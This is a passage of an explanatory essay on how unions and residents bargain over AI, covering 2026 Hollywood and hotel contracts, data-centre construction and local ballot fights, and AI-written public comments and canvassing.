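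Journalists have a clearer case of enforcement. Management at Politico, an American news company, introduced AI reporting tools without the union's permission, and the tools made errors. The union took the company to arbitration, and management dismantled the tools. Axios reports that the NewsGuild, the journalists' union, has 85 to 90 contracts that mention AI.

### The 2026 contracts

All three main Hollywood guilds settled in 2026 without a strike. The writers reached a deal in early April after less than a month of talks, according to *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (Ulaby, 2026). The deal preserves the 2023 rules on AI and adds that a studio must tell the guild if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative system. The guild can then ask to discuss payment, but the studio does not have to pay. The directors' contract has similar notice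 rules and a training programme that employers pay for, according to *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, advice to employers from the law firm Jackson Lewis.

The actors gained more detailed protection. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), replicas that studios can now make from ordinary footage, without a scan, receive the same protection as scanned ones. From July 2027, studios will also need consent before they use a replica to dub an actor into another language.

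The terms on synthetic performers are looser. Studios accept "a principle strongly favoring human performances" and agree not to give a synthetic performer a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". They must show that value compared with both a live actor and a digital replica. If talks fail, the union can ask an arbitrator for damages greater than the wages a human would have earned. The contract does not define "significant additional value", so its meaning will depend largely on the first few arbitrations.

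SAG-AFTRA was expected to seek a simpler rule, under which a producer who replaced an actor with a synthetic performer would pay the equivalent of the actor's wages into a fund. Journalists called this the "Tilly tax", after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" whose debut in 2025 angered the union. Two studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*) that the studios would not consider it, because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects the bargaining process itself to deter producers from using synthetic performers, since it could delay a production by about a month.

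### Had AI made a strike cheaper for the studios?

Pay rose more slowly under the 2026 contracts than under those that followed the strikes. In TheWrap, *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* lists the actors' earlier pay rises, and *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports their latest vote.

| Contract | Strike | Rise in most minimum rates, year by year | Votes in favour |
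|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, 2023 | 148 days | 5%, 4%, 3.5% | 99% |
| Writers, 2026 | None | 1.5%, 3%, 3%, 3% | 90% |
| Actors, 2023 | 118 days | 7%, 4%, 3.5% | 78% |
| Actors, 2026 | None | 3%, 3%, 3%, 3% | 91% |

The bargaining model predicts smaller pay rises if the studios' fallback had improved, but other causes explain them at least as well. The 2023 rises followed the highest American inflation in forty years. By 2026 studios were making fewer shows, and the WGA (2026) cited "industry contraction" when its members approved the deal. Writers also put their health fund ahead of pay. The WGA projects that the fund will gain at least $321 million over four years, including $280 million in new money from the companies. The lack of a strike is weak evidence either way, because well-informed sides can settle without one.

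The studios called synthetics hypothetical, which suggests that they did not yet count on them as replacements, although a studio planning to use them would also have had reason to play them down. Technical ability was probably not the main obstacle, since Crabtree-Ireland saw "very little distinction" between what synthetics and replicas could do. But American courts have held that only work by a human author can be copyrighted, which makes a wholly generated script hard to protect from copying. Sky News' *SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative deal with studios, in bid to avoid strikes* (2026) adds that synthetic actors cannot win Oscars and that screenplays must be "human-authored" to be eligible.

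A replica is more useful to a studio as a temporary substitute. During the 2023 strike, studios had unfinished films that needed a few more scenes or new lines of dialogue. Replicas could supply some of these, which would make them an inside option, like the extra oil that British power stations burned during the 1984 miners' strike. The 2026 contract prohibits using replicas this way when the use requires the actor's consent and the actor could have refused to work. Video game performers had already won the right to suspend their consent during a strike, after striking for almost eleven months in 2024 and 2025.

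There is no clear sign that better AI tools had made strikes cheaper for studios by 2026, but the actors' union took the risk seriously enough to bargain over it. The protection it negotiated may be hard to enforce during a strike, because strikes usually begin after a contract expires, and under American law the duty to arbitrate new disputes generally expires with the contract.

In December 2025, members of the British actors' union Equity voted overwhelmingly in an indicative ballot to refuse digital scanning at work. The vote had no legal force, and studios that can build replicas from existing footage have less need for scans.

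### Hotels and casinos

UNITE HERE, which represents hotel and casino workers in North America, has bargained over a wider range of technology. *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win* (Harrison, 2026) summarises the union's own account of the results. In 2018, with contracts for nearly 100,000 hotel workers about to expire, the union asked for a process that would apply to any new technology during the life of the contract, instead of negotiating over one device at a time.

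Management must now give up to six months' notice, explain what the technology does and negotiate before introducing it. The rules cover software and AI as well as robots, including tools that change a job without eliminating it. Any new jobs that result stay in the union, and displaced workers get severance pay and the right to be recalled. Employers resisted, and a former union president recalled that technology was the last issue settled both in Las Vegas, where members were preparing to strike, and in a long strike against Marriott in several cities.

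The union later used these rights to change how employers deployed technology. One app assigned housekeepers rooms one at a time, sending them back and forth along corridors with heavy carts. Housekeepers in Las Vegas collected their own data on its effects and won back the right to plan their route. When casinos installed automatic drink dispensers, cocktail servers recorded how much bartending they still did. Arbitrators then made the largest awards in the union's history, and the machines no longer saved the casinos money.

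About a quarter of the union's members had such rights by the end of 2019, and roughly two-thirds have them today. The union chose these examples, so they probably show its better results. They also come from work that still needs people in the building. The dispenser case is the most useful to other unions, because the arbitrators made the employer pay for the human work that remained rather than banning the machine.

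### Technology workers

Few technology workers have that kind of protection. Tim Newman of TechEquity, an advocacy group, says in Axios that high wages and corporate perks gave them an "illusion of protection" and made them avoid unions. Axios adds that companies are now using AI as a pretext for layoffs that please Wall Street. If so, companies can cite AI to lay off these workers even when it can't do their work, and most have no contract under which to challenge the decision.

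Federal law gives them little help. The WARN Act of 1988 requires large employers to give notice of mass layoffs, but Congress wrote it with factory closures in mind, and it does not work well for remote staff and contractors.

Some tech workers have begun to organise. Sean Fern, a software engineer and union member, describes a "large groundswell" among tech workers who have realised that even a good engineer can lose a job overnight, though this is his impression. At ZeniMax, a video game company that Microsoft owns, a union has won a contract that requires AI to support workers instead of replacing them. Management must notify the union and negotiate before introducing new AI tools, much as hotels must.

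### Stronger bargaining rights

Three American think tanks sympathetic to unions proposed changes to labour law in autumn 2026. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* supports the PRO Act, a bill that passed the House of Representatives in 2020 and 2021 but not the Senate. The bill would fine employers who illegally dismiss union supporters, help new unions obtain a first contract, and stop employers from permanently replacing strikers.

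As evidence, the institute cites the limits on surveillance and the protections against losing jobs to AI that unions have already won. The Hollywood and hotel contracts support this, but the unions that negotiated them were already strong. A new union facing a hostile employer might win much less.

American employers must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions. The facts of the case often determine whether they must also bargain over a decision to automate, or only over its effects on staff. The ban on permanently replacing strikers would clearly cover hiring a new employee, but an employer could argue that software which takes over a striker's tasks has eliminated the job instead of filling it.

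Business groups object that the PRO Act would override state laws that let workers refuse to pay union fees. Supporters answer that everyone covered by a contract benefits from it and should help pay for it. Business groups also object that the act would allow picketing of companies that are not part of a dispute, a tactic British miners used in 1972.

### Bargaining across a whole industry

If a union bargains with one company and it agrees to limit AI, a competitor without a union can automate and undercut that company. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that, partly for this reason, high membership alone is sometimes not enough, and recommends agreements that cover a whole industry. The Hollywood studios already bargain jointly, as do port employers on each American coast.

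In Europe, such agreements can cover workers who have not joined a union. The OECD found that coverage was high and stable only in countries where unions negotiate with many employers at once, including some where few workers belong to a union. Across the OECD, collective agreements covered 33.6 per cent of employees in 2023/24, more than twice the share who belonged to a union. But the OECD warns that high coverage can hide weak unions and expired agreements.

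Federal law largely prevents American states from creating such systems for ordinary private employees. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* argues that Congress should lift that restriction for bargaining over AI. In 2024, Massachusetts voters approved a version for drivers who work through apps such as Uber. Federal labour law does not cover these drivers if they are independent contractors. A union that signs up a quarter of active drivers can negotiate for all of them.

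The Roosevelt Institute also recommends industry standards boards, where representatives of workers, employers and usually the public recommend or set minimum terms. California created one for large fast-food chains, whose minimum wage rose to $20 an hour in April 2024. Michael Reich and Denis Sosinskiy, at the University of California, Berkeley, found higher pay, small price rises and no loss of jobs after the increase, but Jeffrey Clemens, Olivia Edwards and Jonathan Meer estimated that the state lost about 18,000 fast-food jobs as a result.

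Employers say that uniform rules suit large companies better than small ones and that higher labour costs encourage automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo support the claim about automation with evidence that employers automate jobs that pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere. Advocates of uniform rules reply that the rules stop companies from competing by cutting pay, and that a board or an agreement can regulate the technology as well as wages. This reply works for restaurants and hotels, which must stay near their customers, but software companies can move work abroad, where an American agreement would not cover it.

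### Whether legal rights can replace strikes

Some legal rights do not depend on the threat of a strike. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which SAG-AFTRA lists among its gains of 2024, protects everyone's voice and likeness from unauthorised AI copies. A California law of the same year voids some vaguely worded replica clauses if the performer signed without a lawyer or union. Both laws help people who have never joined SAG-AFTRA, but they only protect against copying, so they do not help an actor who loses a role to a synthetic performer that resembles no real person.

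German works councils, which employees elect, have stronger powers. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor staff, and an arbitration panel decides if they cannot agree. But works councils cannot legally call strikes or veto job cuts. They can only insist on negotiating over planned cuts and on compensation for the people who lose their jobs. German law therefore gives employees more control over how an employer uses technology than over whether it replaces them.

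Even UNITE HERE seeks government action in addition to contracts. Aramayo, one of its leaders, asked a Senate committee for regulation of bias and transparency and for easier collective bargaining. Regulation would also cover hotels without a union, but it depends on someone reporting violations, and workers who can be dismissed for complaining may stay silent.

Workers also usually need some power to obtain legal rights. Most of California's fast-food workers had no union contract, but they had held short strikes for a decade with the support of a large service workers' union that was influential in state politics. When the legislature created a fast-food council in 2022, restaurant companies collected enough signatures to suspend the law until a referendum. The companies accepted the present council a year later in a compromise, after the union's allies agreed to drop a proposal to make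 the chains legally responsible for how their franchisees treated workers.

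## Unions and residents in the dispute over data centres

Unlike actors and hotel workers, who bargain over AI that could replace them, construction unions bargain with AI companies that need their members to build data centres. These are the large buildings full of computers that run AI. The companies also need land, water, electricity and permits, so people who live nearby can bargain by withholding their consent.

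Five technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centres in 2026, as Levy (2026) reported in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms*. Developers have looked for large sites in remote rural areas, where conservative farmers and ranchers have joined left-leaning environmental groups to oppose the projects. In New Mexico, an environmental group challenged the state's permits for wells that would supply Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex for Oracle and OpenAI.

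Electricity is harder for developers to find than land. Gibbs (2026), in *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers*, cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research on the wait for a new grid connection, which is commonly four to seven years where the grid has little spare capacity. Pennsylvania had 1.5 gigawatts of data centres operating in September 2026 and proposals for another 32.2 gigawatts. (One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Many of the proposed centres will probably never be built.

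Skilled workers are also scarce. According to GBCA's *OpenAI partners with building trades to support AI infrastructure growth*, OpenAI estimated that its growth plans to 2030 would require about 20 per cent more skilled tradespeople than currently exist. That estimate looks high for one company, but union branches were struggling to recruit apprentices fast enough.

### What construction unions gained

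Data centres brought work when other building was shrinking. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that spending on their construction reached a record $6.5 billion in July 2026 and totalled more than $133 billion over two years. Private spending on non-residential construction, excluding data centres, fell by nearly 8 per cent in the year to June. In Northern Virginia, members of Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers got many more hours of work, and the branch took on hundreds of new apprentices.

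In March 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), an alliance of 14 unions with more than 3 million members. The announcement by NABTU (2026) covers apprenticeships, safety and labour standards, as well as cooperation on public policy and "project entitlement" (getting permission to build). OpenAI put $1.5 million into training and recruitment. The unions and their contractors already spend over $2.5 billion a year on training, so the promise of union work was worth far more to them than OpenAI's contribution.

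The first project under the partnership is an Oracle and OpenAI campus in Saline Township, Michigan. NABTU's *North America’s Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement* (2026) says the project will employ more than 2,500 tradespeople and apprentices under a union agreement. The president of the developer's parent company called Michigan's union workforce "a huge factor" in the choice of site, but he was quoted in a union press release, where he was unlikely to say otherwise. Neither announcement mentions protection for other workers whose jobs AI might replace.

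The unions gave the companies political help as well as labour. Levy describes packed council meetings where union members answer residents' complaints in ways that executives rarely do. An electrician who lives in the county can probably defend a project more convincingly than a lobbyist from California. The unions could withdraw this support. So far construction unions have mostly asked for construction jobs, but Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) argues that public hostility to AI puts them in a good position to demand job protection and a share of the profits.

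### The unions' campaign against moratoriums

In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York stopped new permits for very large data centres while the state wrote rules for them. This was the first statewide moratorium, according to *New York contractors decry state's data center moratorium, the nation's first* (Thibault, 2026).

Matthew Aracich, who leads the building trades council on Long Island, objected within days. In *Debate data centers on facts, not moratoriums* (Aracich, 2026), he argued that regulators could already reject a project that the grid could not serve, and that a ban would send jobs to other states. He defended a proposed data centre in the town of Brookhaven, saying its developer would pay for a new substation and its closed cooling system would need only enough water to fill one Olympic swimming pool. These are good answers for one well-designed project, but they do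 not show that other projects would meet the same standard.

In September, unions including those of the electricians and plumbers formed the American Infrastructure Alliance with OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone. The alliance says it wants responsible growth. Bomey (2026), in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*, describes its purpose more bluntly as fighting moratoriums.

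### The ballots of November 2026

Gallup found that about seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area. Residents worry about electricity bills, water and noise, and about officials' often secret negotiations with developers.

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). They sided against data centres in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Granville, Piqua and three other Ohio towns approved outright bans. Four more banned data centres that use over 25 megawatts, a small fraction of what a large AI campus needs.

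Residents have somewhat less power than the results suggest. Some of the Illinois measures were advisory, so officials could ignore them. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, although Gallup's poll suggests many other towns would have voted the same way.

The exception was Harwood, a small North Dakota town whose council had already rezoned 320 acres for a data centre. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that residents voted 325 to 105 against stricter reviews of large developments. The measure would have required an independent technical review and a public hearing, but would not have affected the data centre already under way. The mayor, who opposed the measure, denied that the vote was simply a referendum on data centres. *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily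 News, 2026) reports that Voices of Harwood, the residents' group behind the measure, attributed its defeat largely to a campaign against it.

Opponents of data centres also won more powerful offices. In Georgia, Democrats took control of the commission that regulates electricity companies for the first time since 1996, after a campaign in which data centres' effect on bills was a major issue. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Ruddock (2026) notes that groups funded by AI investors spent millions on the elections with little success. But she cautions that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race, and that many voters cared more about the price of groceries.

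### How residents can stop a project

Conserve Ohio, a volunteer movement with supporters in both parties, backed ten of the Ohio measures. All ten passed, several with more than 70 per cent of the vote. The measures amended city and village charters, which work as local constitutions. A council can repeal an ordinary zoning rule at its next meeting, but in Ohio only another public vote can change a charter. A developer therefore has to persuade thousands of residents instead of a few council members.

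In Port Washington, Wisconsin, Carri Prom and other residents used a weaker method. They collected signatures for a measure that requires voters' approval before the city gives tax breaks to large developments. It passed in April 2026 by about two to one. Refusing a tax break could make a project unprofitable, but would not prohibit it. The measure also came too late to affect the $15 billion OpenAI and Oracle campus that had prompted it, according to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026). Business groups sued the city over the vote, and Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) reports that a judge let the vote go ahead but warned that the result might not stand.

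Residents elsewhere have tried to reverse officials' decisions. In Frederick County, Maryland, they gathered 21,029 valid signatures for a referendum on an ordinance that opened 2,600 acres to data centres. A successful referendum of this kind cancels the approval, so it can stop a project before building begins.

Residents can also vote out officials who support data centres. In Festus, Missouri, four council members lost their seats after supporting a $6 billion data centre, according to OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026).

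### The split among unions

The unions' disagreement became public in August 2026, when Don Slaiman, political coordinator of the electricians' Local 26, defended data centres in the New York Times. He argued that people who want to keep streaming films, banking online and talking to chatbots should support the buildings that make this possible. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in the Guardian in September that unions should unite against data centres because of the technology the centres make possible.

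Each man was defending his members' bargaining position. A new data centre increases demand for electricians, but it may also give an office manager a cheaper alternative to clerical staff. Neither union can easily compensate the other, because Local 26 cannot share its construction work with bookkeepers.

But there are manual and office workers on both sides of the dispute. The Teamsters, who represent many drivers, want laws to keep a human "safety operator" in autonomous vehicles. The American Federation of Teachers works with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI, and its president does not support a national moratorium on data centres. In Nevada, some unions want more projects and others want a moratorium, according to The Nevada Independent's *Some Nevada unions love data centers* (2026).

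The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, includes unions of both electricians and office employees. It asks state legislatures to limit how employers use AI to watch workers and to require human oversight of AI in health care decisions, but it has avoided joining the opposition to data centres. This position takes no work away from its member unions, but it leaves the most popular campaign against the AI industry largely to residents' groups. Mills Rodrigo considers this a missed opportunity. A week after the election, the organiser Stephen Lerner also urged unions to join the residents, in Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026). If the AFL-CIO did so, it would risk a break with the construction unions, which are among its most powerful members.

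### After the buildings are finished

A data centre needs far fewer people to run it than to build it. Construction workers have bargaining power only while companies want to expand, because a strike by them would not shut down existing data centres. Dockworkers are in a stronger position because ships have to be unloaded every week.

The unions also depend heavily on data centre work. Other construction is shrinking, so members would struggle to find equally good jobs elsewhere, which weakens the unions in negotiations. An electrical apprenticeship usually takes about five years, so many who started in 2026 will qualify around 2031, whether or not the boom has lasted. Most American construction workers do not belong to a union, so in many places a company can hire a non-union contractor.

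The partnership with OpenAI is the unions' main attempt to make their gains last, since they hope to use the Michigan agreement as a model for later projects. They are also working with other companies, including Microsoft, which agreed in April to provide free AI courses for construction workers, according to Axios' *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom* (2026). Training may help members find other work, but it does not oblige Microsoft to hire them.

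### Moving to another town

A developer that loses a vote in one town can often build in another. Gibbs reports that developers increasingly choose sites by how quickly they can get electricity, which suggests that many are not tied to a particular place. By August 2026 more than 100 local governments had banned or restricted data centres, and McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) values the projects they had blocked or delayed at $64 billion. That is less than a tenth of what the five largest builders expected to spend in 2026.

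But each new ban makes it a little harder to find another site, and a statewide ban rules out many at once. By August, legislators had introduced moratorium bills in at least 15 states. Maine's legislature passed one in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project at a former paper mill. Her elected successor, Hannah Pingree, and Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, have both called for a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a national moratorium, which would leave companies with only foreign sites.

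More local votes were scheduled for December. Hollis, Maine, was due to vote on the 8th on a 180-day moratorium, and Mandan, North Dakota, on the 15th on a ban on data centres that use 25 megawatts or more (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

### Courts, states and Congress

Developers can challenge local bans in court. The developer of a proposed $3.6 billion data centre is suing the village of Lordstown, Ohio, claiming that the village imposed its ban after the developer had applied under the old zoning rules, according to CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*. State governments can also often limit or cancel towns' decisions, because American towns get their powers from their states.

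Congress has made it easier to build the power supply for data centres. On 3 December 2026 President Donald Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which cuts the time opponents have to sue over energy projects from five years to 150 days, as Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026) reports. It also gives the federal government more authority over power lines that cross state borders. Its main provisions concern energy projects rather than local zoning, so a town may still be able to refuse a data centre, but its residents will find it harder to delay a power line that serves a data centre in the next county.

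The act also responds to one of the residents' main complaints by requiring federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the sponsors, expects these data centres to contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, about $35 billion more than under the old rules. Even so, protesters opposed to the bill gathered on 30 November at the Brooklyn office of Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives. The House passed the bill the next day by 249 votes to 176.

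## AI-written letters, comments and canvassing

Residents who opposed data centres had to collect signatures, attend council meetings and vote. But much political participation between elections consists of writing and talking, and AI can now write to a legislator, comment on a proposed regulation or argue with a voter by text message.

### Why officials pay attention to letters

The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner write in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that the effort of writing a letter has long shown officials how much an issue matters to the public. A petition signature shows less commitment because signing takes seconds, though someone had to put in the effort to collect it. Volunteers show the most commitment because they give up whole weekends.

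Letters are weaker evidence that constituents care about a bill when they take little effort to produce. Suppose a legislator thinks it equally likely that many of her constituents care about a bill and that hardly any do, and then receives 1,000 letters about it. Her conclusion should depend on how likely those letters were to arrive in each case. The figures below are invented to illustrate this.

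| Cost of a letter | Chance of 1,000 letters if many people care | Chance if few people care | Chance that many care, given the letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evening's work | 80% | 5% | 94% |
| A few cents, for groups that have the software | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Almost nothing, for anyone | 95% | 95% | 50% |

The last column is the first percentage divided by the sum of the first two, so in the top row it is 80/85. A lobbyist can rarely find 1,000 people to spend an evening writing about a bill that bores them. But if letters take almost no effort to produce, the legislator learns nothing from reading them.

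Checking names would solve only part of this problem. If the legislator confirmed that 1,000 real constituents had approved the letters, she would know how many people agreed, but not whether they cared enough to do more than press a button.

Economists have measured a similar loss in hiring. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* summarises a study by Cui, Dias and Ye of 5 million cover letters on Freelancer.com, a website for short-term jobs. Applicants who used an AI writing tool got about 51 per cent more callbacks. But the link between a well-tailored letter and a callback became about half as strong, and employers relied more on applicants' previous work. Each applicant gained by using AI, but together they made cover letters less informative. Legislators have no work history for a stranger who writes to them, but they may know a lot about a union or church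 that has been active in the district for decades.

### Fake comments before chatbots

American federal agencies usually have to invite public comments before they issue a regulation. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and the New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

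The broadband industry had paid for a $4.2 million campaign in favour of repeal. According to Common Dreams (2021), it hired marketing firms that were supposed to recruit supporters with gift cards and prize draws. Nearly all of the firms instead invented the responses, 8.5 million in total, at a cost of roughly 50 cents each. Three firms agreed to pay $4.4 million. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about the fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. One college student also used a script to submit about seven million comments supporting net neutrality.

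The manipulation was easy to detect because only 6 per cent of the comments were unique and seven texts made up 38 per cent of the total. It did not require a language model, but one could have worded every comment differently. The fake comments probably did not decide the result, since the FCC's chairman had announced his plan for repeal before most of them arrived.

The number of comments on other federal regulations also began to rise long before ChatGPT. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted the comments published on regulations.gov, the site most agencies use. The yearly average rose from about 46,000 in 2000–07 to 279,000 in 2008–15 and 1.52 million in 2016–25. They point out that the law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. The arguments carry more legal weight, so one well-researched objection can matter more than a million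 copies of a slogan.

But journalists and politicians do pay attention to the totals, and until recently anyone could inflate them without writing anything. The Regulations.gov form asked how many people a comment represented, accepted any number up to 999,999 and added it to the public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe a test that raised one count from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on new rules for federal grants, when the true figure was about 164,000. The government removed the question in September 2026.

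### Can legislators tell the difference?

In 2020 Kreps and Kriner tested whether state legislators would treat AI-written letters as genuine. Students wrote letters for and against policies on six issues, and the researchers gave these as examples to GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. They then sent about 7,200 legislators 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3.

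Legislators answered 17.3 per cent of the human-written letters and 15.4 per cent of the AI-written ones, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* (2023). Response rates were almost identical on gun control and health, but about 4 percentage points lower for the AI letters on policing, taxes and reproductive rights. Some AI letters contained mistakes that revealed their origin, such as one from "Rebecca Johnson", who described herself as a single father.

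A reply shows only that an office thought the writer might be a constituent, so it isn't evidence that the legislator changed her mind. GPT-3 is also long out of date, and current models rarely make such mistakes, so the small gap that Kreps and Kriner found has probably closed.

### The campaign against a Southern California air-quality rule

The best-known recent case is a vote by the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered rules that would have charged fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage electric ones. The board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. It rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

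The consultant Matt Klink had organised the emails through CiviClick, which advertised itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Klink is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board.

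The evidence that AI wrote the emails is weak. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive said the company had not used AI tools in this campaign, although it offers them to clients. He had earlier described contacting more than half a million people to find supporters. The district's staff wrote to 172 of the supposed senders to verify the emails. Only five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the emails. Staff also found several emails from one CiviClick address that appeared to come from different people. Some of the emails were therefore probably false, but five replies are too few to estimate how many.

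The effect on the vote is uncertain too. Klink's claim that the platform "made the ultimate difference" comes from a sponsored article about his own campaign. Almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, about 250 people joined the meeting online or in person, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if the board restricted gas appliances. The vote was so close that any of these could have mattered.

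### New cases and laws in 2026

Similar complaints followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten people denied sending emails that opposed air-quality rules in their names. In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked prosecutors to investigate both Californian campaigns, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). By August, officials in Ohio were also dealing with seemingly fake comments against renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026). In most of these cases, nobody has established whether AI wrote the messages. Either way, officials who discover that some constituents never wrote to them have reason to distrust the other messages they receive.

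In response, California passed a law in July prohibiting organisations that employ lobbyists from faking public support or using people's names without permission. In September it passed SB 1159, under which AI systems do not count as members of the public in the state's laws on meetings, records and rulemaking. SB 1159 also bans using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted an agency. KALW's *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions* (2026) quotes Senator Christopher Cabaldon, who wrote the bill, asking how staff could find three or four real people among 30,000 automated comments in 48 hours.

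The law may not help churches, unions and associations much. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) points out that no agency had previously treated AI as a person. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, objected that officials cannot reliably tell which comments came from people. Officials might question commenters who have a legal right to remain anonymous, or dismiss real people's comments as AI-written.

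### Campaigns with fewer volunteers

Volunteers give a candidate labour as well as evidence of support. They phone voters, send text messages and knock on doors, so a union or church that can supply a few hundred of them can ask the candidate for a promise in return. Television and direct mail have already replaced some of this work. AI could replace more of it because, unlike an advertisement, it can hold a conversation.

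Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 18 professional canvassers from AppcoUK, a British fundraising company that had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. They paid the canvassers £140 an hour and offered prizes of up to £1,000 for the best results. Online participants exchanged messages with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, or discussed an unrelated topic with an AI. The researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person. Each participant then received a £1 bonus and chose how much of it to give to Save the Children.

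| Conversation partner | Participants | Extra donation per person, compared with the unrelated chat |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,528 | 21.3p |
| Professional canvassers | 1,019 | 6.6p |

The AI therefore raised more than three times as much extra money as the canvassers did. That ratio is imprecise, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p, but the AI's lead is very unlikely to be due to chance.

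An earlier experiment in the series suggests that AI wins partly because it writes fast. Champion debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced almost 300 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. More factual claims made a conversation more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true.

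The format suited AI in other ways. Canvassers normally work face to face or by telephone, and here they could not paste in prepared answers. Participants were paid to take part, whereas a voter can ignore a text message. The donations were tiny, and about four and a half months later neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Hackenburg and colleagues add that the AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against people the audience already knows and trusts, such as a colleague from the same union.

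Candidates have already tried AI callers. In 2023 Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, used one called Ashley. Daniels lost her primary the next year. The consultant Taryn Rosenkranz warned in Tech Policy Press that any technique everyone uses risks becoming spam. If voters stop answering automated messages, volunteers who knock on doors will become more valuable. For now AI seems most likely to replace volunteers who send texts, and least likely to replace those who persuade their own neighbours.

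### Simulated respondents and AI-run consultations

Officials may also use AI to estimate what people think without asking them. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 descriptions of American survey respondents, including their age, race and party, and asked it how each had voted. Its answers closely matched the real voting patterns. An official could put hundreds of questions to simulated respondents in an afternoon, and would have less need to ask a union or church what its members wanted.

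Simulated respondents can be misleading, however. James Bisbee and colleagues found in 2024 that ChatGPT reproduced Americans' average feelings towards social groups fairly well, but its answers varied much less than real people's. Slightly rewording a question changed the results, as did repeating it three months later. Newer models may do better, but they still have little data on new or local issues.

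Detailed interviews can make simulations of people more accurate. Joon Sung Park and colleagues used two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans to build a simulation of each person. The simulations predicted people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as those people repeated their own answers two weeks later. But the researchers had to interview everyone first, and would have to do so again as opinions changed.

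Even an accurate simulation predicts what people would say, which may differ from what they would do. A town council might have learned from one that residents disliked a data centre, but not whether they would organise to vote the councillors out.

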